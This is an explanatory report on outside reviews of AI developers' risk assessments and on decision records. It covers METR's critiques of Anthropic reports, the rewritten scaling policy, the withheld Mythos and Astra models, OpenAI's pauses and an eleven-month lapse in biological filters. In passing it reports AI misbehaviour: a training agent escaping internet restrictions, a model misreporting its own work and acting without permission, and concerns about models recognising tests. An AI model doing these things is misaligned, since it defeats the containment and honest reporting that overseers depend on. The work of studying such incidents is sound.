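METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised the report in early March, which led METR to drop 2 significant and 6 minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had traced bad goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, when earlier stages might also produce them. All the dropped issues concerned the report's reasoning or its presentation of evidence, so fixing them improved the argument but did not by itself make the model safer.

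### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic also relied on this survey for the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report. METR accepted that section's conclusion but not its evidence, in a review it finished in late April and published in May.

The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer, "unlikely". Three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

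In its March review, METR accepted that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned through correspondence, only when it examined the survey a second time, that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR pointed out that the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. The late discovery suggests that a single review can easily miss an error of this kind.

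One missing answer out of 16 hardly changes the result. The follow-up could matter more, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied high risk. If four people misread the question, and two answered too high and two too low, the follow-up would correct only the high answers. The final count would then make the model look less capable than the staff believed, even if every conversation was neutral. METR worried that employees might also feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries.

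The survey's wording may have pushed employees' answers in the same direction. Its opening described the survey as a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and a label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues.

METR took two other problems more seriously. The survey's lowest answer option was "below 50%", and METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately. A bigger survey would not solve either problem. If 1,600 employees had all chosen "below 50%", the true probability could still have been 2% or 45%.

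The argument also had two gaps that even a perfect survey would not have closed. First, AI might speed up progress dangerously without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while humans choose the direction of research. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before fields such as biology.

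METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also produced an updated review, expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest" to the report's description of the improvements.

### Agreement with a conclusion

METR gave each claim two ratings, one for the quality of the reasoning and one for whether it agreed with the claim. On the main claim, it recorded significant issues with the reasoning but also "Agree". A headline that mentioned only the agreement would be accurate but would make the February report look much better than METR thought it was.

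METR relied on its own tests and the model's public record, so it could probably have agreed that the risk was very low even if Anthropic had submitted an almost empty report. Agreement was nearly as likely for a bad report as for a good one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it is very weak evidence of the report's quality. The rating for reasoning is much more informative because it depends on what Anthropic wrote.

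Evidence from public use also comes too late for a release decision, which requires good enough evidence beforehand. By May, months of uneventful public use were decent evidence that Opus 4.6 was not automating dangerous research, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. If the model had been dangerous, the evidence from those months would have been actual harm.

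### The August 2026 risk report

METR had much less material when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

The section makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR had raised this concern in both of its sabotage reviews and may have influenced Anthropic, but many other researchers were raising it too, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that METR did. Anthropic also included a review in which Claude, its own model,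 evaluates the assessment.

In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized METR's response as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR had reached a similar split verdict in May. This time, the documented changes were to the review itself. After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but did not change any conclusions.

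METR had far greater access for a later review and raised a more consequential disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

### Who controls the review

Anthropic decided what METR could see, and its control over publication varied from one review to the next.

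| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted draft, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Checked for confidential material; changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
| Research section of February report, May 2026 | Private supplement, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | Could redact or veto; no redactions |
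| Misalignment section of August report, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; no redactions |
| Research section of August report, November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact; METR could disclose this |

A veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose a reviewer writes ten reviews, four of them harsh, and the developer blocks two of the harsh ones. The public sees eight reviews, and the share of harsh ones falls from 40% to 25%. In the two spring reviews, Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

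A company that picks its own reviewer can avoid one it expects to be hostile. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one at least for the next report.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data,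 legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and still need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic can therefore still block publication by at least one specialist in biological risk, a subject on which outsiders have particular reason to want an independent view.

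### Disputes over METR's independence

CNA reported that before the October announcement, researchers and evaluators had worried that developers could sway outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs argues that six people from METR are not enough to audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams with decades of established practice behind them. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement and hoped other developers would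 copy it.

Anthropic justifies private access by saying it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can read the material and publish a reasoned conclusion instead. METR can say when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR staff have also said that developers' willingness to share information limits outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity does.

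These are reasonable answers to the worry about censorship, and METR's published criticisms show that it will tell Anthropic when the company's evidence is poor. The answers are less convincing on dependence, because METR needs continued access to do this work and Anthropic can end it. Sharing an office may help the METR team hear about problems early, but it may also make the team more reluctant to embarrass people they see every day. After the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

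Private evidence also forces the public to rely on the reviewer's account of it. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist, so nobody else can judge whether METR read them correctly. By contrast, Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that five employees originally gave other answers to the survey, so any reader could see that the later claim about "none of the participants" needed explaining. Publishing the evidence lets other people check both the developer and the reviewer. Where publication would be dangerous, a second reviewer with the same access could do some of that checking.

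### From corrected reports to safer models

METR's reviews show that outsiders can find errors in a developer's assessment and that the developer will sometimes correct them. The number of corrections is a poor measure of how much good this does, because restoring the word "modest" counts the same as rewriting part of an argument about where harmful goals come from. It also excludes errors that both METR and Anthropic missed.

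An outside review would improve safety only by changing what Anthropic does. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 10% of use to nearly all of it. METR thought this could give much better assurance about whether the model was misbehaving. If Anthropic had made the change in April, evaluators would need a record of its earlier plans to tell whether the review was the reason.

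## Records of decisions over time

A decision record is a dated entry that states what a developer planned before an assessment, what the assessment found, what the developer then did, and what followed. Developers rarely publish their original plans, so outsiders have to piece them together from system cards, blog posts and interviews. The result often fits more than one explanation.

### What a record must contain

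Someone has to write down the plan before the assessment begins. It has to be specific, such as "Release on 1 June to all customers, with a filter on typed text", because a vague plan like "We will release the model when it is safe" fits any later decision. The plan should also include a result that would change it, since an assessment can't affect a decision that no finding would alter.

The record should include the finding as the assessor first reported it, before anyone negotiates the wording. The decision needs a reason and, where several reasons applied, a note of which would have been enough alone. Any dissent should be recorded too, since it shows what else the company considered and lets later readers check who was right. The record also needs a forecast of what would have happened without the assessment, and the outcome on a date the company set in advance, so that nobody can choose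 a date when the results look good.

An entry for the invented chemistry model, whose filter missed photographed questions, might look like this:

| Part | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 3 April | Release on 1 June to all customers, with a filter on typed text. Delay if more than 5% of dangerous requests get through. |
| Finding | 20 April | 46 of 50 photographed questions about poisons got past the filter. |
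| Decision and reason | 24 April | Delay release to 22 June and extend the filter to images. The finding was enough alone; no other work needed the extra time. |
| Dissent | 24 April | The sales director objected that a rival's model already answers these questions. |
| Expected result without the assessment | 24 April | The engineers' own test plan of 3 April did not include images. Two engineers gave a 40% chance that they would have closed the gap before release anyway. |
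| Outcome | 22 September | In three months the filter blocked 15 serious requests that arrived as photographs. Two are known to have got through. |

If there was a 40% chance that the engineers would have closed the gap anyway, the assessment's expected contribution is 60% of the 15 blocked requests, or 9. Blocking these requests didn't necessarily prevent harm, because some of the senders may have been unable to make a poison or may have gone to the rival's model.

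### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which guard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and theft of the model. Anthropic had committed beforehand to apply stricter protections if its tests could no longer rule out the danger. The tests no longer could, and Anthropic followed its rule. Of the decisions on the public record, this one comes closest to how a safety framework should work.

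When Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it concluded that the policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, such as its classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version according to GovAI, published a more detailed account at the same time. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on these subjects much better than they would have without something very like the policy.

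Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but that much of the work was coordination. Staff had to build the classifiers into live products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure other companies offering Claude ran the same checks. The people who could do this worked in several departments and had other priorities. A public goal with the leadership's support made it easier to get their help.

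Karnofsky's account is more persuasive than a general claim that the policy worked, because other employees could confirm or deny the details. But it is still a recollection by someone with a stake in whether the policy worked. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this one. He is also unsure whether the protection was worth the effort.

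Competition might explain part of the decision. Other companies have added similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its own influence, but such filters could equally have been becoming normal practice, in which case Anthropic would probably have built them a little later without the policy. Most of those companies had their own safety frameworks by then, so their decisions don't show what a developer without one would have done.

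If Anthropic's plans from before it adopted the policy in September 2023 already included dedicated classifiers for biology, the policy deserves less credit. Notes from May 2025 could show whether anyone had proposed releasing Opus 4 without the stricter protections, but not how much harm those protections prevented. Nine months after the release, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk had been high.

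Karnofsky gives a more mixed account of security. The policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly by limiting how fast data can leave its network. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less glamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A decision record would correctly show that the policy changed what the security team did, even if the company ended up no safer overall.

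### Pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

The old policy's next thresholds would have required much stronger protections, which people generally took to include keeping state-backed hackers from stealing the model weights. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

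Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. GovAI describes the same problem as a perverse incentive that could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

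This admission is stronger evidence than the claims of success, because employees have little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about their own company. However, it partly serves Karnofsky's interest, because it supports the policy change he had spent a year arguing for.

The pressure matters more when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic says that it often was. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. An entry reading "threshold not crossed, release as planned" could therefore come from careful judgement or from a wish to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold. Dissent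 is the part of the record most likely to show which, if employees can enter it without needing permission from the person they disagree with.

### Removing the pause commitment

Version 3 dealt with the incentive by removing the penalty. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but they also contained an escape clause. GovAI explains that this clause first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. It later covered any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

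The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 protections remain a firm commitment, but protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic mainly argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

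Critics read the change as a broken promise. Some recalled Anthropic employees telling them many times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a rule was never a commitment if its author could rewrite it once it became burdensome. For many of them, the conditional pause had been the main reason to support such policies. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression. He says such policies were meant to speed up work on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal.

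GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. It expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted far more scrutiny than admitting to high risk in a published report. It also feared that other developers would weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Its view improved on closer study, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If Anthropic was going to proceed anyway, GovAI preferred that it say so rather than use the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk. But GovAI notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

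Anthropic could have kept the penalty and relieved the pressure by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold, although few organisations could have done that job in early 2026.

Decision records could test some of this disagreement. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should be more willing to declare thresholds crossed under the new policy. It did declare its threshold for AI-accelerated research met in November 2026, which fits the prediction, but its models were also much more capable by then. If the critics are right, there should be cases where Anthropic went ahead although the old policy would have stopped it. To find them, readers would need each new entry to include what the 2025 version of the policy would have required.

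### Mythos and Model 2

On 24 February 2026, the day it published version 3, Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company first held a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before. The model passed. In April, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview but gave access only to a limited set of partners, and only for cybersecurity. It did not make models in this class generally available until June.

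Anthropic says it held Mythos Preview back largely because of its cyber capabilities. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. An assessment therefore seems to have driven the decision, but not the one required by Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from that policy. Under the policy, Anthropic had judged catastrophic risks to be low, and it expected the risk from new biological weapons to stay low even after a general release. Version 3 of the policy did not cover cyber operations, and GovAI points out that earlier versions had only listed them as a capability under assessment.

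Anthropic withheld a model and then built strong cybersecurity safeguards, although its policy required neither. This weakens the argument that the company needed a formal policy to build good safeguards. When it later assessed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that breaking their cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Karnofsky could reply that Anthropic had learned how to build such safeguards from its work on biological classifiers. The danger was also easier to see by 2026, since a model that breaks into a web browser is a clearer warning than a biology trial with ambiguous results.

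Competition is a poor explanation for the restriction in April, because it would normally push a company to release its best model. There may have been other commercial reasons for the restriction. Working with a few large partners brings publicity and some revenue, and makes it less likely that a customer will use the model in a damaging attack. Competition might explain the release in June, since rivals may have been catching up. Anthropic had also said in April that it was developing the safeguards needed for general access, and these may have been ready by June. A list of release conditions written in April, with a required score for the safeguards, would help to separate these two explanations.

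The 24-hour review should have its own entry. Anthropic later described problematic actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview, and problems in its own safety processes that it found only after staff had started using the model. An outcome entry could compare those problems with what the reviewers expected and show whether a longer review would have found them.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. If so, Model 2 is not another case of restraint, because there was no planned release for an assessment to cancel.

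Mowshowitz considers several explanations plausible for why Anthropic kept Model 2 private. Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, while a broader index put it only about a month of normal progress ahead. Anthropic may also have thought the model too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would speed up competitors. A dated proposal from before the training run, stating the model's purpose, would probably show which explanation is right. Keeping Model 2 private leaves some of the risk in place, since staff use it heavily for coding and generating data.

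### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown that summer mainly to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

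The dates suggest that the incident mattered more at first. OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. That determination can't have started the pause, although earlier test results might have. The determination did lead OpenAI to extend its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

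These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, and says that securing its research systems caused great expense and delay. A company that only wanted good publicity could have spent less. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure and, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes, was heading towards a stock market listing, so investors and regulators would both have wanted to see a serious response. The most useful record would be a note from late July, before the determination about Astra, stating whether OpenAI meant to pause if Astra tested well below the threshold.

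On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

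An incident triggered this pause, but the safety case may have made it broader. If other training runs relied on the same assumption, the argument for their safety had failed too, and OpenAI had a reason to stop more than the run that went wrong. Even a mistaken safety case could reduce harm in this way, because people would know what else to stop when one of its assumptions failed. But a worried company might have stopped everything without a safety case. The minutes of the meeting between the first stop and the wider pause would show whether anyone used the document to decide how much to stop.

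OpenAI made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. A good record would show whether OpenAI had met both conditions by 1 October. On 28 September, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If those documents included the original plan, they could form part of each run's decision record.

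On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the clearest recent case of an assessment stopping a release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Wall Street Journal reporting in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead with a task without asking permission.

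The commercial cost was probably modest, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI could reuse the underlying model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right. If customers would have disliked a deceptive model, an ordinary product review might have stopped it too, and the safety assessment would deserve only part of the credit. Entries the product team wrote before seeing the safety results would help show how much credit the assessment deserves.

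In his February retrospective, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI's two pauses are partial evidence against this prediction. OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic did not, and it cited a threshold in its framework as one of its reasons. But the pauses lasted only a couple of weeks, and both followed incidents.

### Which decisions reach the public

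Companies choose which decisions to publicise. Suppose a developer makes 50 release decisions, and assessments change 5 of them. It announces 4 of those 5 and only 4 of the other 45. Assessments then changed half of the decisions the public hears about, but only 10% of all the decisions the developer made.

In most of the decisions above, a company held something back, and companies like to announce such decisions. OpenAI revealed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI. A company would be much less likely to publish a blog post about releasing a model after its staff had raised an alarm. Some companies do publish unflattering material. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a lot of alarming information that the company could have withheld.

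To prevent this kind of selection, a developer could number its entries in sequence, so that gaps would be visible, and let an outsider choose some at random. Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal to create complete, central records of its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. The company designed this for security, but the same system could hold decision records.

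### Plans written before and after the fact

People are bad at remembering what they would have done. After an assessment finds a problem, some people may see the original plan as obviously reckless, while others may think it was obviously about to change. Karnofsky's account of the classifiers covers more than two years of work, and there is no record of what Anthropic would have done in that time without a policy.

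Writing the plan down before the assessment helps, but it creates new problems. A manager who wants the assessment team to look useful could enter a careless plan and then accept the team's corrections. Probably more often, people propose something safer from the start because they expect an assessment, and the record hides the assessment's effect because it shows no change.

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why its ASL-3 protections were adequate. According to Karnofsky, when staff later discussed exemptions from the classifiers or changes to how they worked, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update of the report. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk. A log of final decisions would miss most of these cases, so records should also include proposals that people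 withdrew and why.

### Thresholds that move

Records are hard to compare over time if the definitions change. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledged that many models, including Mythos Preview, would already count as giving "significant help" towards new biological weapons under a very literal reading of its threshold. It said this reading did not match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording, which it had done by August. Mowshowitz reports that the new definition focuses on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and he worries that this ignores other routes to a weapon.

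The threshold for automated research has also changed. In an earlier version of the policy, a model reached the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that it would then make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. GovAI notes that version 3 dropped both that threshold and the promise. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, which the old policy had treated as a higher level.

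These revisions may be improvements, since a threshold that many harmless models cross is a bad one. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants the bar for changing one to be much higher while a decision is pending. Each entry should at least record the threshold's exact wording at the time, so that a reviewer can judge the same model under the old and new definitions and see whether the rewording changed the result.

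### Assessments that rightly change nothing

Counting changed decisions would penalise a developer whose plans were sensible to begin with and reward one that often proposed dangerous ones. It could also lead assessors to demand pointless changes.

In August 2026, Anthropic cited its risk report in arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's view that these safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's report may have correctly supported the decision not to pause, or it may have given false assurance. The decision looks the same in both cases, so a record of it would be of little use without a statement, written before the report, of what result would have led Anthropic to pause.

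Such a statement would be especially useful for risk reports because a bad result doesn't automatically stop a release. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new policy, points out that the reports still inform release decisions, and that they may be more honest when a bad result doesn't force the company to stop. This is reasonable, but the lack of an automatic rule also makes the reports' influence harder to see. If the executives can't name any finding that would have changed their minds, the report probably had little chance of affecting the decision.

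Even with good records, it may take a long time to learn whether assessments help. Suppose that one assessment in 20 reveals a serious problem that no one would otherwise have noticed. A researcher would need records of 59 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05). At Anthropic's rate of one risk report every three to six months, 59 reports would take roughly 15 to 30 years. Developers make smaller decisions far more often, such as whether to exempt a customer from a classifier or let a training run continue. Records of those decisions would accumulate much faster, but they would reveal less about the rare decision that might cause or prevent a catastrophe.

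## Assessments checked against later events

A decision record can show that an assessment changed what a developer did, and later events can show whether the assessment was right. Suppose a developer states that no outsider can use its models without a biological filter, and two months later someone finds thousands of outsiders who can. The statement was false, even if many people had approved it. Few claims in risk reports are specific enough for later events to refute them this clearly.

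### Scoring a forecast

A researcher can score a forecast only if it gives a probability, an event and a date, as in "There is a 2% chance that by 31 December we will find outside users whose requests skip the biological filters." A rating such as "very low but not negligible" gives none of these. One reader may take it to mean one chance in 50 and another one in 100,000, and neither can tell what would have to happen, or by when, for the rating to be wrong. Even after a catastrophe, the developer could defend the rating by saying that very unlikely events sometimes happen.

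The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of finding a safeguard gap at 2% and another puts it at 20%.

| Forecast | Score if a gap is found | Score if no gap is found |
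|---|---|---|
| 2% | (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 | (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 |
| 20% | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The assessor who gives the higher probability of a gap scores better if one turns up and worse if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the average score therefore penalises overstating the risk as well as understating it. If gaps turn up in only 2% of cases, an assessor who always says 2% will average about 0.02, and one who always says 20% will do worse, averaging about 0.05.

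A single gap is a point in favour of the second assessor, but it is weak evidence of her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. An assessor who was always pessimistic would have scored just as well. A researcher needs about 60 forecasts of 20% to check, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, that the events happen about 20% of the time. Rare events require far more forecasts, with about 750 needed to check forecasts of 2% to within one percentage point. These numbers are for independent forecasts. Several forecasts about one company's filters probably aren't independent, so more would be needed.

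A risk report's conclusion depends on dozens of smaller claims, for example that the filters cover all outside traffic, or that test environments have no connection to the internet. Many of these turn out true or false within months, whereas nobody can collect hundreds of outcomes for catastrophes. A developer that attached probabilities to 30 such claims in each report, and published two to four reports a year, would have 60 to 120 scored forecasts after one year.

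The Brier score covers only the questions asked, and the worst failures may be ones nobody thought to ask about. A catch-all forecast would help. For example, a company could estimate a 15% chance that, before its next report, it will find a serious safeguard failure of a kind the current report doesn't discuss.

A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the assessment was bad. Suppose engineers attack a filter 1,000 times in realistic ways, get through 20 times, and estimate that the next attacker has a 2% chance of success. If that attacker gets through, the assessment was sound and the developer had bad luck. Now suppose the engineers never tested photographs of questions, and half of those get through. A 2% forecast that covered photographs was wrong, even if no attacker ever sends one. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to ask what a competent assessor could have found out at the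 time.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its earlier ratings had been wrong. From May 2025 until April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

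A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never received the exchanges that the classifiers should have flagged. Anthropic discovered the gap some time after publishing its February report, as Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* notes, and had to go back through the raw transcripts to look for misuse.

The vetting of contractors was too weak to make up for the missing filters. Outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic says many of them could not have screened out even low-level malicious actors. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026. Because the filters were missing, contractors did not need a universal jailbreak of the kind Anthropic was paying outside hackers to find at the time.

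Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for misuse in every message people sent through the platforms during the gap. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from everyone else. Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful research, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

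This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, provided that Sonnet 5 did not miss much. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, who matter more because Anthropic thinks a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access he needed. The job would also have given him an excuse for asking dangerous questions. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from real attackers, a random sample of 30 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Even a reader who saw one might not recognise it, since a red-teamer's job is to behave like an attacker.

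Anthropic's February report rated the risk from its models "very low". Anthropic now says the risk at that time was low, and admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The original assessment was wrong. The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic published the rating, and an assessor could have found it by using a contractor's account to send a harmless test question that the classifiers should block. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic was lucky and the gap led to no harm.

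An assessor who had given such a gap a 2% chance would now score 0.96. But the February report contained no forecast to score, because nobody had asked the question. METR probably would not have caught the omission, since its published reviews that spring covered sabotage and automated research.

Anthropic concluded that the discovery made other undetected problems of this kind more likely. A second failure on the same platforms supports this. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, with no classifiers blocking biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took model weights or customer data. But the access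 path had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found it only because of the tip. If Anthropic had estimated the probability that more such problems existed, it could have scored that estimate in its next report.

### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

Anthropic also said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It rated the risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, judged that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

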